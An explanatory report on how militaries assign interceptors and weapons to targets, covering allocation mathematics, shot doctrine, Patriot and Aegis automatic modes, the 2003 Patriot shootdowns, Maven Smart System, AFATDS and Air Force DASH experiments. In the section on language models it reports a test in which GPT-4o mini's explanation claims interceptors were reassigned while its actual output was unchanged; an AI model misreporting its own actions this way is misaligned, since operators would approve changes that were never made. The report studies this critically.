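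In one of Hosein and Athans's numerical examples, 100 missiles attack ten assets, ten missiles to each, and any missile that gets through destroys its target. The defender has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. If all of them must fire at once, the best assignment defends five assets with four interceptors per missile and abandons the other five, and an expected 3.9 assets survive. If the defender can observe the results of a first round before firing a second, it fires one interceptor at each missile, expects about 40 missiles to get through, and has 100 interceptors left to fire at them. At least 7.1 assets then survive on average. Hosein and Athans conclude that observing the results roughly doubles effectiveness.

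Even when the defence can look at the results of the first stage before firing again, it may leave some assets undefended. With only 100 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.8, the method fires 70 in the first stage and leaves three of the ten assets undefended in that stage. When the weapons differed in quality, using the better ones first, with kill probabilities of 0.7 and then 0.5, saved at least 7.7 assets, while the reverse order saved at most 7.2.

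These results assume that the defender knows which missiles have survived and where each one will land. Hosein and Athans (1990) point out in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* that without predicted impact points, a defender cannot choose which assets to save and can only try to destroy as many dangerous missiles as possible.

*Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004), a review of this research, gives a simpler measure of the benefit of looking before firing again. If each shot has a 0.9 chance of success, firing two at once destroys the target with probability 0.99. Firing the second only after a miss gives the same probability but uses 1.1 shots on average.

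When there is time to fire one shot at a time, the best policy follows from a recursion. Let $F(S,T)$ be the most target value that the remaining shots $S$ can destroy on average among the surviving targets $T$:

$$F(S,T)=\max_{i,\,j}\Big\{p_{ij}\big[V_j+F(S-i,\,T-j)\big]+(1-p_{ij})\,F(S-i,\,T)\Big\}$$

The formula includes two outcomes for each possible shot $i$ at target $j$. With probability $p_{ij}$, the shot hits, which gains the target's value $V_j$ and removes both the shot and the target from the problem. Otherwise, only the shot is removed. The program calculates the value of each resulting position in the same way, until either the shots or the targets run out. This method, called dynamic programming, becomes slow for large problems because the number of positions can double with each additional shot.

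Choosing the best immediate shot can fail here for the same reason as in the static problem. In an example from Glazebrook and Washburn with two weapons and two targets worth 1 each, this greedy rule destroys an expected value of 1, while the best policy destroys 1.81. Assigning both weapons together, without observing the result of the first shot, would already destroy 1.8. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the greedy first choice, and observing the result adds only 0.01.

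Time limits how often a crew can check the result of one shot before firing another. Laird estimates that an anti-ship missile flying at twice the speed of sound, launched from five nautical miles away, leaves about 15 seconds to choose a response and carry it out. An interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile, so there may be no time for a second shot. There may be time for several against a ballistic missile or a slow drone that radar detects far away.

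### Shot doctrine and interceptor stocks

Shot doctrine is an armed force's standing rules for how many interceptors to fire at each missile and when to check the result. In *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions in a Networked Air Defense Environment*, a 2017 thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Summers writes that the US Army's policy at the time was shoot-shoot-look, in which the crew fired two interceptors, checked the result and fired again if necessary.

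Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, a study accepted for publication in 2025, provide formulas for comparing such rules. Suppose the defender plans salvos of $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_K$ interceptors against one missile and stops as soon as a salvo succeeds. If $N$ is the total over all the salvos, then:

$$P(\text{leak})=(1-p)^N \qquad\quad E(\text{interceptors used})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\,(1-p)^{\,s_1+\cdots+s_{k-1}}$$

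The chance that the missile gets through depends only on the total number of interceptors allotted to it. The average number used depends on how the defender divides that total into salvos, because the defender fires a later salvo only if all the earlier ones have missed. With a kill probability of 0.7 and at most four interceptors per missile, the formulas give the first two columns of figures below. The last column applies them to an attack large enough to use up a stock of 100.

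| Planned salvos | Chance of a leak | Average number used | Missiles stopped by 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at once | 0.8% | 4.00 | about 25 |
| 2, then 2 | 0.8% | 2.18 | about 46 |
| 1, then 3 | 0.8% | 1.90 | about 52 |
| 1, then 1, then 2 | 0.8% | 1.48 | about 67 |

Every rule protects equally well against a single missile, but the first uses up the stock more than twice as fast as the last. The table also fits an earlier result, cited by Atkinson and Kress, that each salvo in the best sequence against a single missile is at least as large as the one before. Firing two first makes more sense if the crew doubts it will get a second chance, for instance because the radar may be busy with other missiles by then.

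Atkinson and Kress assume that the defender doesn't know how many missiles will come. They keep two separate measures, the expected number of missiles that get through and the expected number of interceptors used, and look for rules for assigning interceptors that no other rule beats on both. Combining the measures into one score would require someone to decide how many interceptors stopping a missile is worth. Keeping them separate lets the commander see the trade-off and make that choice.

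They also add jamming, decoys and directed-energy weapons, which they treat as unlimited. These make the look less reliable. When an interceptor hits a missile, the result is usually clear, but a jammed missile may keep flying on its old path for a while, and the crew then fires an interceptor at a missile that is no longer a threat.

Stocks matter because interceptors are expensive and slow to replace. Atkinson and Kress put the cost of each at $2 million to $10 million, and American spending on missile-defence munitions in 2023 and 2024 at more than $1 billion. In October 2024, Iran fired about 200 ballistic and hypersonic missiles at Israel.

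The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 used up interceptors much faster than the United States was buying them. CNN reported that July that American forces had fired more than 100 interceptors, and possibly as many as 150, from THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. That was about a quarter of the American stock. The United States had produced 11 the year before and expected 12 more that year. At that rate, replacing 100 would take over eight years. The figures do not include how many interceptors were fired at each missile, so it is unclear whether a different shot doctrine would have saved many.

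Kill probabilities can also change during a war. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, after Russia apparently modified its missiles to manoeuvre in their final approach. An interception rate includes missiles that nobody fired at, so it is not the $p$ in the formulas. But a program that kept using August's kill probability in September would have assigned too few interceptors, or predicted protection that no number of shots could provide.

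### Learned policies and language models

Exact dynamic programming cannot handle large attacks, so researchers have trained programs to estimate the value of a position, meaning a particular mix of interceptors, missiles and surviving assets. *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues, 2000) applied this method to a defender who allocates interceptors over a series of engagements. Researchers usually simulate many engagements and adjust a formula until it predicts roughly how much the defender will save from each position. The program then chooses the shots that lead to the positions with the best estimates.

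Summers applied a related method to a network of air-defence units. The journal version, *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies in a networked air defense environment*, reports that the computed policies outperformed the American rule of firing two interceptors at each missile. *Improving Air Battle Management Target Assignment Processes via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Liles, 2021) models uncrewed combat aircraft defending one asset against cruise missiles that arrive at random times.

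These results come from mathematical models in which the researcher decides how the attacker behaves, and the estimates of what an interceptor will be worth later depend on that choice. If the simulated attacker spreads its missiles evenly, the estimates do not account for an enemy who sends cheap drones first to draw out the interceptors.

The German Aerospace Center study *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* tested a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, in a simulation with ten interceptors, ten missiles and three assets. At regular intervals, the program sent the model a text listing distances, closing speeds, times to impact, priorities and the previous assignment. The model returned a row of target numbers within one or two seconds. The interceptors stopped all ten missiles, and conventional methods did about equally well in the same scenario.

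The test was easy because the missiles did not manoeuvre and there were as many interceptors as missiles. The program's main loop also started from a conventional solver's assignment, and the prompt told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. The program might have done just as well by never changing the solver's assignment.

The study also includes a sample reply with an explanation that interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned to deal with the most dangerous threat, but the row of numbers in the reply is identical to the previous assignment. The program checks whether the row has the right format and obeys the limits, and it switches to a conventional solver after repeated errors. Neither safeguard checks the explanation, so an officer who read only the explanation would approve a change that had not been made.

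### A decision aid for ship defence

Laird's own decision aid, Athena, recommends which of a ship's weapons should engage which air, surface and underwater threats, and when. It uses integer programming, which finds the best answer among whole-number choices. Athena first rules out pairings that cannot work, such as an air-defence missile with a torpedo, or a launcher with a target it cannot turn towards. It checks the pairings for three time periods, predicting each target's position from its present course and speed.

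Each remaining pairing gets a reward, which is the product of four factors:

- the target's priority, which is 10 times the cube of a threat rating from 0 to 3, times its chance of hitting the ship
- the estimated kill probability, which falls with range
- an urgency factor, which rises as the spare time before the last possible shot runs out
- a penalty for waiting, which divides the reward by 2 in the second period and by 3 in the third

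The program then chooses the set of pairings with the largest total reward. It assigns at most one weapon to each target and cannot use more ammunition than the ship has.

Cubing the threat rating gives small judgments a large effect. A torpedo with a rating of 3 and a 0.5 chance of hitting has a priority of 135. A fast attack boat with a rating of 2 and a 0.9 chance has a priority of 72. Raising the boat's rating to 3 lifts its priority to 243, above the torpedo's. Laird allows the ratings to be fixed in advance by target type, so an officer in the middle of an attack may never see this choice.

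In a test with four threats, Athena reduced 72 possible pairings to 11 and found the best set in about two seconds on an ordinary laptop. It engaged an incoming air target at once, left a slower underwater one until later, and engaged a surface craft before the craft was close enough to fire on the ship. A larger test, with 13 threats, four weapon systems and 312 pairings, took about three seconds according to Laird's summary, or about two according to the abstract.

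Athena looks ahead more narrowly than the methods that weigh possible outcomes. It predicts where visible targets will be and assumes that every shot succeeds. If a target survives, the operator or the ship's system has to rerun the program with the new situation. Athena has no forecast $q$ for undetected missiles, so it cannot calculate an interceptor's value against them. The user sets a minimum reward, which saves some ammunition by excluding the least useful shots.

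It also trades targets off against each other less than its description suggests. In the formulation Laird gives, only the ammunition limits connect one target to another. When there are enough rounds, each target gets its highest-scoring pairing, so the joint calculation gives the same answer as ranking the pairings for each target separately. The two can differ only when a particular type of round runs short.

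Athena was a stand-alone demonstration. Users typed in all the data, and Laird took the weapon characteristics from open sources. He proposed that on a ship, either an operator could approve its recommendations or it could send them directly to the fire-control system. He considered the automatic option most useful when almost everything nearby is hostile and there are too many threats for people to handle.

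### Engagement rules in Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, the combat system on many American destroyers and cruisers, already offers both options. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes how crews prepare "doctrine statements". These are stored rules for how the system treats tracks, based on features such as speed, altitude, direction and whether they respond to an identification signal. A captain can have different rules ready for open sea and for a strait busy with airliners.

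In the less automated modes, Aegis prepares an engagement and a person must act before anything launches. In Auto-Special mode, the system fires at any track that meets the conditions of an active rule unless someone stops it. A physical key in the ship's combat information centre must also be in the right position before weapons can launch.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and missiles, has a similar division. John Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* that operators approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system engages targets by itself, and operators can only intervene to stop an engagement.

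Commanders who use an automatic mode decide earlier, when they write and activate the rule. At that point they know what kind of target they expect but not which particular object will meet the conditions. For those objects the system passes the fourth planning test, because its output determines what happens unless somebody interrupts within seconds. Neither Scharre nor Hawley gives the formula the systems use to divide interceptors among several missiles, so their accounts do not show how far either system trades one target off against another or holds interceptors for later.

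### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world and were not specific to Iraq. The Tornado had not answered the battery's identification signals, and the board thought the most likely reason was that its transponder's power supply had failed. The battery also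 lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not get a wider picture of the airspace from other units.

The error up to that point was that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile. The crew's response then depended on their rules and training for missiles. They believed it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognizing false alarms. It judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course.

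In Scharre's account of the F/A-18 case, the engagement logic played a more direct part. The Patriot system displayed a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready", intending to prepare them without yet firing. But the system was in automatic mode, so it engaged the false track once the launchers were ready. White's aircraft was close enough for the interceptors to home in on it. Either a correct classification or a mode that left the decision to fire with a person would have prevented the launch.

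Neither shootdown resulted from a poor allocation of scarce interceptors. An assignment program takes the identity of each track as given, so a better optimizer would still have assigned an interceptor to the Tornado.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's record against ballistic missiles a substantial success but found three shortcomings: identification equipment that performed poorly, too little shared information about the airspace, and an operating procedure that was largely automatic. The procedure suited the heavy missile attacks for which the Army had designed it. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while its roughly 60 units operated below about 41,000 coalition flights.

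Even a very reliable classifier is dangerous when it sees friendly aircraft often enough. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million sightings, two million sightings would produce two errors on average. The same error rate would hardly matter in a short, dense attack with few friendly aircraft nearby.

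The board recommended better identification equipment, closer links between Patriot and other sensors and units, and more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. Hawley's work suggests that operator involvement is the hardest of these to achieve. Operators spend long periods watching a system that is nearly always right, and then have seconds to recognize when it is wrong. Giving them a button to stop the engagement does little unless they have the skill and information to know when to press it.

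## Maven Smart System and the artillery software it feeds

In Maven Smart System, as American officials have demonstrated it, a person chooses a weapon for a particular target while looking at it on a screen, whereas Aegis and Patriot crews write firing rules before they know which objects the rules will apply to. The data-analysis company Palantir supplies the software, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon started that project in 2017 to use software to search drone video for people and vehicles. Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of data on one map. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. The system also handles the steps between finding a target and striking it, including the choice of weapon.

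### One target's path through the system

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated those steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party summary of the talk, includes a transcript and captioned screenshots. In the demonstration, image-recognition software drew boxes around vehicles in drone video. Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a car park, according to a press report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). When the user right-clicks on a vehicle and nominates it, the vehicle becomes a card on a "target board".

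The board resembles those office teams use to track projects. Each card moves left to right through columns that Flecto lists as deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA and complete. BDA stands for battle damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike did.

To assign a weapon to a target, the software looks for the best asset to strike it. Stanley called this "course of action generation". Military planners use "course of action" to mean a proposed sequence of actions with the forces and timing it needs, but here the software only matched one vehicle to one target. The top match was STRYKER1, an armoured vehicle with a .50-calibre machine gun, 750 rounds and a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. Nearly all of that time must be driving, because a bullet from that gun covers a mile in a few seconds.

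A person then selects an asset, but accounts differ on how much choice this involves. CSIS describes a user comparing the strike assets in the area. Kevin Baker, in an essay excerpted in skybrian-links' *Kill chain*, also describes an officer selecting from ranked options. In Flecto's summary, the operator approves the top match and only answers yes or no at each stage. The difference matters for the fourth planning test, which is whether the software in practice determines what is done. An officer who sees five ranked assets may notice that the second is only a minute slower and is needed less elsewhere, but one who sees only the top match can't make that comparison.

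After the selection, the user can order the strike from the same screen. Baker writes that the software either sends the target to another officer for approval or moves it straight to execution, depending on the user. For artillery, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that Maven automatically sends the target information and fire orders to the units once a person approves them.

Aircraft can receive targets in a similar way. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports a Palantir representative's example in which the company's software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, told Rozouvan that a human stays in the loop but that each military can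 decide, within legal bounds, how far to automate targeting. The same software may therefore require more approvals in one armed force than in another.

In the last step, the user watches the result through drones or other sensors and records the damage. The demonstration ended with a panel that listed the target as destroyed and the strike as free of collateral damage, each at more than 95%. Flecto's captions don't indicate whether a person or a program produced those percentages.

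### What the recommender compares

The part of the demonstration that chose the vehicle has a name, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender". Stanley did not use it in his talk, according to the transcript. It comes from Flecto's caption to a screenshot, so the first-hand source appears to be the screen in Palantir's own video. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on a military news site, uses the same name and lists what the tool considers, but gives no source for either. The published lists of factors overlap without matching:

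| Account | Basis | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Pentagon demonstrations | Time to strike, distance, fuel |
| Flecto | Screenshot from Stanley's demonstration | "AGM match", time to target, distance, fuel, munitions |
| Sandboxx | None given | Suitable ordnance, flying time, weapons loading, positions of friendly and partner forces |

According to Flecto, users can also change how much each factor counts. No public account gives the formula, but a weighted average would be a common choice. Suppose an aircraft scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for the suitability of its weapon, while a rocket launcher scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the launcher ranks first, 0.70 to 0.65. If speed counts for 60%, the aircraft ranks first, 0.70 to 0.66. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the top match for many later targets before seeing any of them.

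Most of the published factors concern how soon and how easily an asset can reach the target. None is a kill probability, although "munitions" or "suitable ordnance" might include one. On this evidence, Maven only partly passes the first planning test. It compares assets by their predicted arrival, but it is not known whether Maven also predicts the damage they would do.

Target value and expected civilian harm are also missing from all three lists. Staff may deal with both at other points in the workflow, for instance by refusing to approve a target or ruling out a weapon. If so, civilian harm is at most a hard limit and doesn't affect the ranking of weapons within that limit.

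### No public evidence of joint assignment

CSIS describes a ranking "for a given strike", and Stanley's demonstration paired a weapon with one target. No public account describes Maven assigning weapons to many targets jointly. The public record therefore supports calling the tool a target-by-target ranking, but not saying that Maven solves the weapon-target assignment problem. A target-by-target ranking can use the only missile able to reach a radar to hit a truck that was also within reach of a gun.

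The screen in the demonstration had a setting called "Continuous Optimization", which might mean that the software does more than rank the assets for each target. Flecto interprets the name to mean that recommendations stay current as the situation changes. Software could do this either by re-ranking the assets for each target every few seconds or by re-solving the whole assignment problem, and the name fits both methods.

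The target board could also connect the choices by removing an asset from later lists once somebody has paired it with a target. Each pairing would then limit the ones that follow, so two teams with the same targets, weapons and software could end up with different allocations if they handled the cards in a different order.

The lack of evidence that Maven assigns weapons jointly is only a weak reason to think it cannot. Stanley's talk lasted about ten minutes. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, an anonymous former senior defence official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not lay out everything the system does. Computing time would not be much of an obstacle, since exact methods now solve very large static problems in seconds. Palantir would more likely struggle to get the inputs. Joint assignment needs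 a value for every target and a kill probability for every feasible pairing, while a ranking by time, distance and fuel needs neither.

### How a commander's guidance becomes settings in AFATDS

Much more is public about the guidance behind the Army's artillery software. The Army and Marine Corps use the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) to command and control artillery. Maven can take information about firing units from AFATDS and send back target assignments and fire orders, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Sandboxx reports that Maven first sent a fire order to an Army rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and that by 2023 it was generating fire missions through AFATDS during real operations in Qatar.

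By 2012, the Army was already claiming that AFATDS did more than support decisions. Its *Weapon Systems* handbook for that year described the program as working out the optimal pairing of weapons with targets and automatically applying the commander's guidance.

Staff prepare that guidance before the fighting it governs. The Army's manual *Targeting* (2015) and its successor, *Army Targeting* (2023), explain how. Intelligence officers identify the assets the enemy commander most needs to succeed. From these, the staff pick high-payoff targets, whose loss would contribute significantly to the success of their own side's plan. The high-payoff target list ranks them by priority for a phase of the operation. While troops are crossing a river, the list might put rocket launchers first, air-defence radars second and command posts third. Once the troops are across, command posts might move to the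 top.

A second document, the attack guidance matrix, is a table that tells the staff when and how to attack each kind of target and what effect to seek. It uses three labels for timing:

- "Immediate" targets take precedence over all others, even if a unit has to break off another attack. The 2015 manual cautions commanders to use this label for very few targets.
- "As acquired" targets are for attack in the order in which reports of them arrive, subject to the priorities on the list.
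- "Planned" targets wait for a scheduled attack.

The staff also write target selection standards, which define how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone acts on it. The standard for a rocket launcher might be a position accurate to within 100 metres and no more than 30 minutes old. If a report doesn't meet the standard, the launcher is only a suspected target, and somebody has to confirm it first.

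The commander approves the guidance, and operators on the fire-support staff enter it into AFATDS. When a request for fire arrives, the program checks it against this guidance. It compares the request with other waiting missions, looks for units in range with suitable ammunition, and checks for boundaries and no-fire areas. It then recommends a unit and a method of attack. Operators can also set in advance which missions stop for a person to review and which go straight to the next station.

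Suppose the commander has marked rocket launchers "immediate" and radars "as acquired", and only one battery is in range. Two minutes after the battery receives a mission against a radar, a drone finds a launcher. The settings put the launcher first, so the battery switches to it, and the radar's crew may meanwhile pack up and leave. An officer can overrule the switch, but if nobody does, the outcome follows from a priority the commander approved earlier, perhaps without expecting to have only one battery in range.

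The effect that the matrix specifies for one target also affects how much ammunition is left for others. Under the Army's 1996 manual on cannon gunnery, 10% casualties are usually enough to neutralize a unit, which puts it out of action for a time, and 30% are enough to destroy it as a fighting force. If each volley causes 5% losses among the unit's remaining troops, it takes three volleys to pass 10% and seven to pass 30%. A battery with 21 volleys can therefore neutralize seven such units or destroy three. Changing "neutralize" to "destroy" in the matrix would leave no ammunition for four of the seven units, even if the priority list stayed the same.

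AFATDS therefore weighs targets against each other, but mainly through an order of priority that people have set, which is cruder than joint assignment. If the program follows that order strictly, it puts one launcher ahead of any number of command posts, even if shelling the launcher is likely to achieve little. "Optimal" in the Army's handbook may mean only the best unit for one mission at a time.

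The manuals tie reviews of the guidance to regular targeting meetings but do not set one interval for every unit. Large headquarters commonly meet daily because their requests for aircraft have to fit the daily air plan. A commander can change the guidance between meetings, but someone has to notice that it no longer suits the battle, and operators have to enter the change. Until then, AFATDS keeps applying the old priorities.

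Attack guidance may also explain "AGM match" on Maven's screen. The Army usually abbreviates the attack guidance matrix as AGM, but the same letters begin the designations of American air-to-ground missiles, and Flecto does not expand them. If AGM means the matrix here, Maven scores assets partly by how well they fit the commander's guidance. A user who can weight that score against speed and fuel can also give it less weight. The guidance would then act like a penalty in an objective function, and a fast enough asset could outrank the kind of weapon the commander asked for.

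### Strike figures from the war with Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites defence officials' figure of more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). Democracy Now! reported the Trump administration's total of 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, which averages about 340 a day and is consistent with the other figures.

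Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons used against them. Of the public evidence, this comes closest to showing that Maven recommended weapons during the war, but it does not establish how often people followed the recommendations.

The target counts don't show that either, because a thousand targets struck is consistent with officers accepting a thousand top matches, changing half of them, or seldom opening the recommender. Staff may have chosen the weapons for many of the first day's targets well before the war, since deliberate targeting suits an opening attack best. The number of targets also differs from the number of pairings, because some targets take several weapons.

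The counts also don't show how long anyone spent on a decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team handling them all would hardly have had time to read the screen. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. To find out how much the recommendations determined the officers' decisions, an investigator would need records of what the software proposed, which alternatives it displayed, how long the officer looked and what the officer changed. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

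Another figure that often appears alongside these, 1,000 an hour, comes from a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the report's "ultimate goal" of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Sandboxx presents the figure as something Maven can already do, and applies it to target nominations rather than decisions. A single strike may involve several decisions, such as confirming the target, choosing the weapon and approving the order. On the first day of the war, American forces struck about 42 targets an hour.

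Baker calculates that if a team of 20 soldiers made 1,000 decisions an hour, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision. A team of that size had matched the work that some 2,000 people did in 2003. The calculation is a fair warning about the goal, but it doesn't measure how long anyone spent on targets in Iran.

On the first day, American forces also hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The building had once been part of a military complex. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people for the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was still military. The Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a part when Democracy Now!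 covered the case.

If Semafor's sources are right, a better way of assigning weapons would not have prevented the error, because it came before the choice of weapon, as it did when the Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile.

The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop disputed a broader conclusion people drew from Stanley's demonstration, that AI was running the war. "It isn't," the official said. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the campaign, likewise wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Nothing public contradicts them, and the workflow in the demonstration began with a person's click. Even so, an officer who picks from a ranking might have chosen a different weapon without it.

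### Maven's spread and the munitions it does not yet count

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition program with a place in the Pentagon's budget. An earlier Maven program already had that status, which a 2024 Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) dates to 2023, when the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was in charge of Project Maven. Terrill's October article and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), from September, cover the system's growth, but neither mentions whether the Pentagon met Feinberg's deadline.

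Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. A useful test of the recommender would have experienced planners work on the same targets with and without its ranking, then compare the results. The test could also check whether pairings that each made sense individually used up weapons that other targets needed.

All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use Maven. Every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can also use it under an agreement of 1 October. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August. These numbers are weak evidence of how much Maven is used for allocation, because people use it for many other things. The Marines, for instance, now file their situation reports in it.

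The kinds of data Maven takes in matter more. According to Defense One, Stanley said in September that the war had revealed a need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. The department is also working to add force readiness, supply chains, budgets, and modelling and simulation. Stanley's remark suggests that planners lacked an adequate view of future stocks during the campaign, in Maven or elsewhere.

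A ranking without that view can waste scarce weapons. Suppose a scarce missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying each of 100 targets and a plentiful bomb has a 0.85 chance. A ranking by kill probability puts the missile first all 100 times. An officer who follows it uses 100 missiles to destroy, on average, five more targets than the bombs would have. Those missiles are then unavailable for targets that aircraft with bombs cannot safely approach.

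With a 90-day inventory, software could begin to account for this and so pass the third planning test, which is looking ahead. As with interceptors, it would also need a forecast of later targets and a value for each missile kept in reserve.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a related extension for artillery. Maven already contains the targets that staff have developed or are working on, which can be used to forecast how much ammunition the guns will need. If it also tracked supplies and transport, it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to review. Firing units now report what they have, what they have used and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, so a program that relied on them might reserve shells for the next day that a battery had already fired.

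## Air Force and laboratory experiments with weapon-matching software

No public source compares the weapons Maven recommended with the ones officers would have chosen without it. The US Air Force has made that kind of comparison in simulated battles. Since April 2025 it has held a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers write software for one part of a battle manager's job, and crews try it out. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The Air Force's model of command and control divides the work into 52 decisions.

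American and Canadian crews took part in the first experiment, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The second experiment moved on to choosing weapons.

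### Ranking weapons in DASH 2

DASH 2, held in July 2025, covered "match effectors", the Air Force's term for determining the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers watched battle managers work without software, then built tools and revised them after each trial, according to Henley's Air Force press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared the speed, number and quality of answers from crews with and without the tools.

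A reporter watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When a tasking arrived, the software ranked the effectors in the area, often with reasons for the ranking, and a battle manager chose from the list. The simulation included aircraft, Army THAAD batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said a complicated task may need two weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. One option on the list can therefore be a small package of forces.

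By this description, the tools did target-by-target ranking, like Maven's recommender, and nothing in the account suggests joint assignment.

The software was clearly faster than the crews, but officials gave very different figures for how much faster. Col. John Ohlund directs the Air Force team that runs DASH, and Maj. Gen. Robert Claude represents the Space Force on that team. Claude gave his figures to several outlets, including The War Zone for its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

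| Account | With software | Without software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in The War Zone | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in 16 minutes | 120 times faster |
| Breaking Defense, from the same figures | 1.25 options a second | one option every 5.3 minutes | 400 times faster per option |
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | no time stated | no time stated | 16 times faster, 30 times as many options |
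| A battle manager, in DefenseScoop | "much faster" | about 10 minutes | no ratio stated |

The accounts probably measure different things. The software took eight seconds to produce a list. If a person then needed most of a minute to read it and choose, the whole job would take about one minute instead of 16, which would fit Ohlund's figure. The lower ratio would then be the relevant one for a commander waiting for a decision.

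### Valid and invalid options

Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Claude, however, told reporters that the options were "not necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for use in cloudy weather. Such weapons home in on heat, which clouds can hide.

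Both statements can be true, because the crews may have made just as many errors. Henley gives no error rate for the crews, so "on par" could mean that both did well or that both did badly. The only percentages are for one company's tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. The Air Force later estimated, without running a new trial, that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

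Claude's example also shows how a program can rank weapons correctly by its own numbers and still recommend the wrong one. Suppose an infrared missile has a kill probability of 0.9 under a clear sky and 0.1 under cloud, while a radar-guided bomb has a kill probability of 0.7 in any weather. The missile is the better choice only if the chance of cloud is below 25%. A program that has only the clear-sky figure for the missile will rank it first whatever the weather. Such errors support Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's doubts about whether software can do weaponeering reliably.

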